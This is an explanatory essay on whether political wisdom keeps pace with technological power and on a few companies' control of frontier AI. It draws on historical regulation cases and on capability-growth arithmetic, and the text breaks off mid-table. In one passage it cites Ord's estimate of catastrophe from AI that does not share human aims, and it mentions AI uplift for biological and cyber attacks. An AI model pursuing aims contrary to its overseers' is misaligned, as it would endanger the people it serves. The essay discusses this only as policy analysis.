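# Political Wisdom, Technological Power and the Control of AI by a Few Companies

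## What the two worries are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought, such as drafting a report or fixing a computer program. The industry grew quickly after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the firms that supply AI are now among the most valuable in the world. Two worries about that growth recur in politics, economics and philosophy, and people often raise them together.

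The first worry is that societies gain technological power faster than they gain the judgement and institutions to use it well. Technological power means what people can do with their tools, for good or harm. The second worry is that a few companies hold decisive influence over AI and so make the choices that political institutions fail to make in time.

Neither worry is limited to one political camp. A September 2026 poll found that 64% of Americans think AI has developed "too fast" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he fears that control of AI could end up in too few hands (Wheatley, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026).

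The second worry is about who decides what AI systems may do and who may use them. A related worry is about money. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that a few dominant AI companies could capture a disproportionate share of the gains, as ANI's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power* reported. He may well be right, but a tax could spread the gains widely and still leave those decisions to the boards of three or four companies.

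### How one worry feeds the other

When politics is slow, decisions fall to whoever builds the technology. In November 2026 OpenAI limited a model called GPT-6 Cyber to security customers it had approved. The model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In the same month its rival Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5.2 but with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass its own verification programmes, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Both restrictions look prudent. But a public licensing body decides who may hold explosives or dangerous drugs, whereas each of these companies sets its own rules for who may use a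 tool that finds ways into other people's computers, and judges who meets them.

When the builders are few and rich, they can also influence politics, by slowing it down or shaping what it produces. *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), by the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato in Social Europe, describes the mechanism. Advanced AI requires such large fixed investment that few firms can supply it, and banks, hospitals, schools and government offices then build their work on those firms' models. A firm's decisions about design, access and price affect everyone who relies on its models much as a regulation would, and the firm can also influence the actual regulations. Fortunato contrasts this with earlier industrial eras, when public bodies mostly kept the power to set market rules. The contrast is probably too sharp, since railway and oil companies had strong influence over some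 American legislatures in the nineteenth century, but the mechanism need not be new to work.

Both directions are visible in an accord that President Trump signed in September 2026 with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip designer Nvidia. It is voluntary and deals largely with measures such as internal and external safety auditors, and Associated Press reported that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. With no federal statute in place, promises from the companies that a statute would have bound partly took its place.

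Delay in regulating AI can also leave it under the control of even fewer companies. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warned that if AI investment collapses, as railway investment once did, dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

None of this makes the loop inevitable. Several company leaders have said that governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI, though it is unclear how much oversight those leaders would accept. American states have passed laws while Congress has not. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese newsletter, notes that New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the state's AI safety law from January 2027.

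### One worry without the other

The two worries are logically separate, and history has examples of each on its own.

In the late nineteenth century, many small American firms sold "patent medicines", some containing undisclosed opium, cocaine or alcohol. Congress considered bills for decades before passing a law in 1906 that made sellers disclose such ingredients. This case illustrates the first worry, because the state was slow to act, but not the second, because no single firm controlled the trade. Similarly, if thousands of small firms could each run an AI model capable of breaking into a power grid, nobody would dominate anyone else, but a slow legislature would be in more trouble than it is now.

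AT&T is the opposite case. For much of the twentieth century it ran most of the American telephone system. Public commissions regulated its prices, a 1956 settlement with the Justice Department confined it largely to regulated communications and made it license its patents, and a later lawsuit broke it up in 1984. The government was slow (the last suit took about ten years), but it understood the company and had the tools to act. Even so, for decades AT&T's management decided which telephones Americans could connect to the network. A capable state facing one giant company still leaves people under what philosophers call domination, meaning that the company has the power to interfere with them at will, whether or not it uses that power.

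So anyone proposing a remedy has to specify which worry it addresses. Breaking up a dominant AI company does not help a parliament act faster, and even a parliament that can act quickly may decide to leave the company alone.

### What a frontier model is

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A company finds these numbers by training the model rather than writing them by hand. In the first stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. The training software then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is about 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. An algorithm works out which small change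 to each parameter would have lowered the penalty, makes the changes, and repeats the process with the next batch of text, on an immense scale.

Later stages of training make this text-predictor useful. The company trains it on examples of good answers, then gives it tasks, such as programming problems, where a test or a grader can score the attempt. Another algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

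So few companies do this because it takes so much arithmetic. A common rule of thumb puts the first stage at six operations per parameter per token. An invented but realistic model with one trillion parameters, all used for every token, would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens of text. One advanced chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 9,500 years, while 40,000 of them would take about three months. The company also needs electricity to run the chips and engineers to keep them synchronized, and it pays for failed experiments as well as the successful run.

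The industry calls the chips and data centres that do this work "compute". Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that less than a third of that went on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and the company's own use of its models. The split is partly an estimate because Anthropic does not disclose it.

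A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at the time, and a frontier AI company is one that trains such models. The label is relative, so a model can lose it within months. Most frontier companies keep the parameters of their best models secret and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

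### The layers of the industry

A frontier model sits near the top of a long supply chain. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, divided the chain into computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. Their hardware layer includes the makers of chip-making machines, which deserve a row of their own because every advanced chip depends on them. From the bottom up, with the main companies as of December 2026:

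| Layer | What companies there do | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip equipment | Build the machines that make chips | ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
| Chips | Design processors, manufacture them and supply memory | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom (design); TSMC, Samsung (manufacture); SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron (memory) |
| Data centres and cloud | House the chips and rent out their use | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle; in China, Alibaba and Tencent |
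| Models | Train general-purpose models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI; in China, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| Applications | Sell the products that people use | OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Meta (Muse) |

The data layer supplies text, images, audio and video from public and private collections, and the large model companies do much of that work themselves.

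Some firms are powerful because they do one thing that nobody else can easily do. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026) described ASML, SK Hynix and TSMC as sitting at chokepoints in equipment, memory and manufacture. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are powerful because they work in most or all of the layers at once. Frost and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, led in models but had little of their own in the layers below. That is starting to change. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share prospectus includes plans to set up its own data centres.

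The companies in the table are less independent of one another than they look, so there are probably fewer separate centres of decision than companies listed. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Along with Microsoft, they also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it sold about $26 billion more to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to FORSMILE.

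At the top of the chain, the newest products are personal agents, programs that buy things, send emails and make bookings for their users. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, argued that people can switch between models fairly easily but will find it much harder to leave an agent that knows their preferences and has access to their bank and calendar. Colville (2026) made a similar case in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. Both draw on work for the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, so they are not fully independent sources. Von Thun also grants that competition between agents is fierce at present, and his argument is a forecast of how that competition will end.

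### Which companies are at the frontier

The second worry concerns the few companies that train frontier models and the suppliers they depend on. AI companies in general are numerous. Rishabh and Shreeti, in *The geography of AI firms*, identified 1,246 of them across 32 economies.

As of December 2026, any list of the leading AI companies would include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November. Which others belong on it depends on the measure used. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that gives models a range of difficult tests, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in all five top places. The best score was 58. Google was the next company, at 50, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Within weeks, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had scored 65.

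Rankings based on user votes give a different picture. On the website Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. In the last full week of November, Google held the top three places overall, Meta's Muse Wonder had the same score as the third, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd. But it was only 39 rating points behind first place, which on the usual chess-style scale means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. Ordinary users barely notice the lead of the frontier models, because it shows up in hard tasks, where most of the danger and much of the commercial value lie.

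Meta is arguably at the edge of the frontier. SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which many reports still call xAI) and the Chinese firms Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not far behind. The gap is small on some tasks. For example, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max came ninth in Arena's separate ranking for building web pages.

### What political wisdom means

The first worry is about political wisdom, which is much harder to identify than companies are. As a working definition, political wisdom is a society's ability to foresee consequences, judge which ends are worth pursuing, and act together in time. Philosophers have used "wisdom" to mean other things, but this definition is useful mainly because it lets an observer ask which of these abilities a society lacks.

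The US Congress at the end of 2026 is a good test. Researchers, campaigners and the companies themselves have all warned lawmakers about loss of control, so foresight is not obviously the problem. Politicians do disagree about ends. Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human intelligence. Joint action is weaker still. The Associated Press reported in December that lawmakers had several bills in circulation but no consensus on the core ideas, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

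Political wisdom differs from intelligence. The physicists of the Manhattan Project solved very hard problems in building the atomic bomb, yet the plan for international control of atomic energy that the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946 never took effect. Political wisdom also differs from expertise. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but cannot determine from that estimate how much lost schooling is worth accepting to prevent them. Good intentions are not enough either. Many supporters of Prohibition in the United States wanted to protect families from drunkenness, but they badly underestimated the criminal trade that the ban would create.

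The definition has two weak points. First, it becomes circular if every bad outcome counts as proof that wisdom was lacking, because the first worry can then never turn out false. A fair judgement has to rest on what people could have known and done beforehand. Second, the phrase "in time" makes wisdom depend on the speed of the technology. The same parliament, taking four years to pass a law, may count as wise when it regulates bridges but not when it regulates AI. Some of what looks like slowness is also time spent hearing objections, which good judgement requires.

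## The claim that technological power outgrows wisdom

Long before AI existed, people worried that technology was advancing faster than their judgement. They have disagreed about what is missing, and each answer calls for a different remedy. What is missing could be moral motivation, if people care too little about strangers and the future. It could be knowledge, if nobody can foresee what a new technology will do. Or it could be institutions, if laws and organisations change too slowly even when people care and know enough.

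### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn first set out the institutional version of this claim systematically in *Social Change* (1922). He separated "material culture", such as machines, buildings and goods, from "adaptive culture", the laws, customs and beliefs through which people adjust to material conditions. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, which he called a lag.

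Industrial accidents were Ogburn's main test. When most Americans farmed or worked by hand, accidents were few, and it made sense for an injured worker to sue whoever had been careless. Powered machinery made injuries common, but judges had given employers strong defences. Under the "fellow-servant rule", for instance, an employer owed nothing if a co-worker's negligence had caused the accident. Ogburn estimated that industry had become dangerous enough to need automatic compensation between 1850 and 1870, but that American states did not have reasonably good compensation laws until about 1915, a lag of about half a century.

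The length of the lag depends on a judgement about when the law ought to have changed, not only on when the compensation laws passed, and critics have attacked the theory on this point. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, found problems of measurement and selective bias and concluded that the hypothesis is unsound. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* attributes the theory's long popularity to social scientists who wanted to appear impartial while taking sides. The accident case holds up fairly well against these criticisms, since few people would now defend leaving injured workers with nothing for fifty years. But Ogburn chose his few examples because he already saw a lag in them, so they cannot show that lag is the rule. He also conceded that with enough planning the adaptation could come first.

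The lag he described also did limited harm. Many injured workers went without help, but then the law changed and later workers did better. Nuclear weapons raised the possibility that people would not survive long enough to correct a lag.

### Russell and Einstein

The philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear destruction in a BBC broadcast on 23 December 1954. It was one of his most celebrated broadcasts, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. In July 1955 he published *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which Albert Einstein and nine others had also signed. The signatories asked governments to stop planning how to win a war between the great powers and to work out how to prevent one.

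The signatories saw two obstacles to abolishing war. The first was institutional, because abolition would require limits on national sovereignty that no government wanted. The second, which they thought more serious, was a failure of imagination. "Mankind" is an abstract word, and people hardly grasped that the danger was to their own children and grandchildren. This failure is closer to a lack of motivation than a lack of knowledge, because the facts about the hydrogen bomb were already public.

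The Russell-Einstein Manifesto welcomed a ban on nuclear weapons only as a first step, because its signers expected both sides to start building them again as soon as a war broke out. They were also certain that any future world war would be nuclear. No world war has tested that forecast, though India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a limited war in 1999 without using the bomb. The manifesto led to a 1957 meeting of scientists in the Canadian village of Pugwash, as Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* recounts, and the conferences that followed gave Soviet and Western scientists a way to talk to one another.

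### Jonas, Sagan and Ord

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), the German-American philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older systems of ethics assumed the effects of an act stay close to it in time and space. An ordinary person of good will could therefore know enough to act well. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet, add up and often cannot be reversed, so past experience is a poor guide to them. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to foresee the consequences of what they do, but cannot fully meet it because their ability to predict falls behind their ability to act.

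In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984), Jonas turned this into a rule for acting in ignorance. Nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, and when the stakes are that high, a pessimistic forecast should count for more than an optimistic one. Jonas called this a "heuristics of fear", and Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* presents it as a corrective to unlimited trust in progress. The rule works when one option is dangerous and the other is safe, but it doesn't settle the choice when both are dangerous, as when a risky line of virus research might also prevent a pandemic.

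The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the claim its best-known wording in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he wrote that many dangers arise because "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He imagined power outgrowing wisdom on many planets, where some civilisations set limits on what their members may do, and survive, while others perish. He mainly blamed poor foresight, but he also named violence and selfishness.

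In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including a 1 in 10 chance of one caused by AI that does not share human aims. He defined an existential catastrophe as one that kills everybody or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. He put the chance of one from all natural causes together at 1 in 10,000. These are one careful person's estimates, and no data could confirm them. His evidence about institutions is easier to check. He pointed out that the international convention banning biological weapons had a smaller annual budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Governments understood and disapproved of these weapons enough to ban them in 1972, but had not paid for anyone to oversee the ban.

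### Moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the boldest case that the deficit is moral. Their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012) developed a series of papers, and their paper *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) gives a short version of the argument. Humans evolved in small groups, with tools that affected only their surroundings and the near future. Their moral feelings still fit those conditions, but they now live in huge societies and have weapons that could end life on Earth.

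The pair also argue that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Killing is easier because a life depends on many conditions, and a killer needs to remove only one. The extreme case is "Ultimate Harm", which makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. No act of kindness could match it, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever.

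They doubted that moral education would be enough, so they called for research into "moral bioenhancement", meaning drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of fairness.

The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that making people more moral must largely consist of making them think better. He also feared that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answered that treated people would act for the same reasons as the most decent people do now, and nobody thinks those people unfree. That is a fair answer, but other objections are harder to meet. People disagree about right and wrong, so they also disagree about what would count as an improvement, a problem that *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* describes as fundamental. The title of Andersson (2014), *Moral enhancement won't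 work for the very reason it is claimed*, states another objection. Voters who refuse a small fuel tax for the sake of strangers are unlikely to volunteer for an injection that would make them care about strangers.

One way around that is to make moral bioenhancement compulsory, and *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reviews the debate over doing so. But a government that could forcibly change its citizens' motives would dominate them more completely than any company does today.

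Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan attacked the evolutionary premise. They compared hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect a predator. On this view, people become more inclusive when they live in safety and prosperity, so ordinary social reform can bring about most of the needed change. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, replied that safety does not stop parents from favouring their own children, or make anyone care as much about statistical lives as about a person they can see. But they conceded that biomedical remedies may not be the most important ones and that none yet exists for many of the traits in question. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* points out that the origin of a disposition does not settle whether it can change, which is what matters in the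 end.

Persson and Savulescu's own examples also suggest that the problem is weak safeguards rather than poor moral character. Pilots, doctors and chefs have hundreds of lives in their hands, and the pair grant that laws and security measures discourage them from abusing that position. Airlines, for example, became safe without any effort to make pilots more moral.

### Amodei on AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applied the claim to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, whose title comes from a scene in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*. He doubted whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. He meant AI that would surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields and would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

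Amodei's main example is a biological attack. Today the people able to release a plague are mostly trained biologists with careers to lose, and very few of them want to kill anybody. The people who do want to usually lack the skill and the patience, but an AI that could guide an average person through every step would give them the ability. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in some relevant areas, though the company was measuring its own product. Amodei conceded that many would-be attackers may lack the patience even with help.

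Amodei also described an institutional failure in the same field. Researchers at MIT ordered DNA containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled the order. No federal rule required suppliers to screen for such sequences. He blamed the slow progress of AI law mainly on money, since an industry that could earn trillions of dollars a year is very hard to restrain. His diagnosis is largely institutional, although he closed by saying that survival depends on humanity's character.

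He has an obvious interest in the question because his company builds AI. The essay called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", arguing that rivals and authoritarian states would carry on. He also listed AI companies, including his own, among the actors who might misuse AI to gain power.

### The argument in four steps

These writers had different technologies in mind, but most of them relied on something like the following argument:

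1. Technology raises the greatest harm that one decision can do.
2. The quality of collective decisions rises more slowly.
3. Trial and error fails once a mistake cannot be undone.
4. So danger grows until wisdom catches up or someone restrains the power.

The first premise is the most secure. The 1955 manifesto warned of a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested one more than 3,000 times as powerful. The number of people who can do great harm also matters. Suppose that one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they had access to one, and that people decide independently. The chance that at least one person uses such a weapon is about 1 in 10,000 if 100 people have access, and about 63% if a million do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" extends this idea to technologies that nobody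 has invented yet.

However, technology also provides defences. Before modern medicine, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and now about one in 25 dies before the age of five. The World Health Organization's campaign of 1967 to 1977 eradicated smallpox, which had killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. The typical person is therefore much safer, even though the worst possible catastrophe has become much worse. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who released smallpox at the world's major airports could undo that work far faster than doctors did it. In biology they are probably right, and Amodei agrees, because germs spread by themselves while vaccines need factories, staff and willing patients. He is more hopeful about computer security, where defenders may be able to keep up with AI-led attacks if they invest enough. The first premise therefore shows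 that the possible harm has grown, but the level of danger depends on the balance of attack and defence in each field.

The second premise is much weaker. Wisdom has no agreed measure, and the claim that it grows "more slowly" than power compares two things that share no unit. Ogburn had the same difficulty with dates. A rough substitute is to take warnings with known dates and see how long governments took to act on them and how well they acted.

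### Three cases

In June 1946 the envoy Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the veto kept. Neither side would risk acting first, and the plan had failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

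Smaller agreements came later. In 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fear of war and public alarm about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth helped bring about the agreement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today.

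The test ban came eighteen years after Hiroshima, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000. Restraint came slowly, but rivals did partly restrain a weapon they both wanted once each could check what the other was doing, which counts against the claim that such restraint is impossible. Monitors can detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, but detecting the training of an AI model from a distance is much harder.

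**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stricter its containment should be. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as evidence of safety accumulated.

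The rules on recombinant DNA arrived in two years, before anyone was harmed. Conditions were unusually favourable because there were few researchers, most of them depended on public grants that the government could withhold, and no industry yet had billions at stake. Asilomar also dealt only with accidents rather than deliberate misuse. In the same decade the Soviet Union, which had signed the ban on biological weapons, built a secret programme that used the new methods to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

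**The ozone layer.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the hypothesis for years. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely.

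The Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, came thirteen years after scientists warned that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer. Much of that time passed before the ozone hole was discovered. A few large chemical companies made most CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes, so the industry's resistance weakened during the treaty negotiations.

These cases count against the second premise as a general law. Collective decisions were quick in one field and slow in another, with no steady trend across the three. The differences seem to depend on how many actors had to agree, whether they could verify compliance and how much money was at stake. Institutions explain these differences better than morals do, since the Montreal Protocol's success did not depend on people becoming more moral.

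### Mistakes beyond repair

The third premise is true by definition when the mistake is extinction, because nobody is left to learn from it. But few mistakes are like that. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering, and UN scientists expect the Antarctic hole to close around 2066. Societies can also learn from accidents far smaller than the one they fear. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link so their leaders could reach each other quickly in the next emergency.

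Many decisions cannot be reversed, even though humanity would survive them. Nobody can recall an open-weight AI model once people have downloaded it, or a living organism once it has spread in the wild. For these decisions, the time between the mistake and its discovery matters most. CFCs were on the market for more than forty years before anyone suspected that they damaged the ozone layer. Such early ignorance is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to steer before its effects are known. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. Companies had chosen chlorine for reasons unrelated to ozone, and Crutzen thought that if they had chosen bromine compounds instead, the damage might have been catastrophic by the 1970s, before anyone knew to look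 for it.

The danger can be serious even if wisdom does not fall further behind technological power, because even a constant risk adds up. A steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year makes one more likely than not within 69 years, and a steady 0.1% chance does so within about 700. For humanity to have a lasting chance of avoiding catastrophe, the yearly risk has to keep falling. If it starts at 1% and halves every fifty years, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 49%. This version of the argument avoids the problem of measuring wisdom, since it depends only on whether the yearly risk is falling quickly enough. Its weakness is that nobody knows the yearly risk.

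### Survival and luck

Civilisation has survived since 1945 partly through luck. This weakens the optimist's argument that people have made such warnings all that time without a catastrophe. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations were very tense. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and partly because ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

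Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors would probably have wanted confirmation from radar too, so a different officer might have caused only fifteen minutes of alarm. The incident can even count as a success for the system, which had put a person with judgement between the computer and the generals. But nobody had designed the system to depend on Petrov's particular scepticism, and he later said he had not been sure he was right.

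The absence of nuclear war so far is good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it barely distinguishes a world that handles nuclear weapons well from one that runs a 1-in-100 chance of nuclear war every year. By the end of 2026 the world had gone 77 years without nuclear war since the first Soviet test. If the true risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of going that long without one would be about 93%. At 1% a year it would still be about 46%, and at 5% it would be about 2%.

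## Why laws arrive after the technology

The Montreal Protocol came in 1987, thirteen years after the first warning about the ozone layer, but spray cans had not become much more harmful in that time. AI improves quickly, so a legislature that spends even three years on it ends up regulating something far more capable than what it first considered. Two ideas from the study of technology, often confused with each other, help to explain why law comes late.

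### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Larry Downes stated as a rule in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. Downes mostly welcomed this lag, according to Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog that opposes most internet regulation.

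Most scholars of the subject are less optimistic. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) brought together many of their concerns. In his chapter, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that the gap is widening because computing and biology have sped up while legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down. As a result, some new technologies have no rules, and others have rules that no longer fit. Marchant gives the example of ground-level ozone, a pollutant. The US Congress tied clean-air rules to a particular ozone standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep revising that standard. Once the agency revised it, the rules no longer made sense.

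The Collingridge dilemma is named after the British scholar David Collingridge, who argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology in its early years but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

The dilemma and the pacing problem can each occur without the other, though Technology Liberation Front calls the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem". A parliament that could pass any law within a week would have no pacing problem, yet in a technology's first year it still would not know which law to pass. By contrast, ignorance explains little of the delay in banning leaded petrol in the United States. It went on sale there in 1923, and public-health experts were warning about it by 1925, but the country did not complete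 its ban for road vehicles until 1996.

The remedies differ too. Faster procedures help with the pacing problem. For the dilemma of control, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, explains that Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies they could correct later. He preferred systems made of many small units to those that depend on a few very large ones with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its few developers and enormous data centres, is close to the kind of system he warned against.

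### Noticing, deciding and enforcing

The time between a danger and a working law has three stages. The first, noticing, ends when lawmakers take the danger seriously. The second, deciding, ends when a binding law is in force. The third, enforcing, ends when an authority can punish a company that breaks the law, which requires staff, money and technical standards.

Legislators may notice problems late because they do not understand the technology. *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, by Rusbridger, recalls a 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how his company could survive without charging its users. Zuckerberg replied that it sells advertisements. Rusbridger also asked ChatGPT how many of Britain's 650 members of parliament have the expertise to question AI companies, and it answered one. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and legislators can hire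 people who know more than they do. Disagreement probably explains more of the delay on AI than ignorance does.

Enforcement gets the least public attention, but specialists worry about it a good deal. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European experts, very few of them from industry, over two rounds in mid-2024. The experts broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful will depend more on how authorities apply and enforce it than on its scope or technical wording.

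### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every d months and a law takes L months to take effect. By then, the measure has grown by a factor of 2^(L/d). Over a two-year delay, it grows by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every seven months and 64 if it doubles every four.

Because growth is exponential, even a modest reduction in the delay matters a lot. At a four-month doubling time, cutting the delay from two years to one reduces the growth from 64 times to 8, whether the government saves that year in noticing, deciding or enforcing. But to hold the growth to a single doubling, it would have to complete all three within four months, which almost never happens with major regulation.

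The best-known figures for d come from METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The doubling time comes from the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates.

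The estimated doubling time depends on which years the trend line covers. METR found a doubling time of 196 days, which it rounds to seven months, for models released since 2019. It found 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, applies the same method to hacking, but it requires 80% success rather than 50% and limits how much text a model may process on each task so that results stay comparable. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and two later models then beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI also calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks at 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months including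 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

The table shows how much task length would grow during three possible delays, including the forty months the European Union took to get from proposing its AI Act to having it in force.

| Doubling time | 12 months | 24 months | 40 months |
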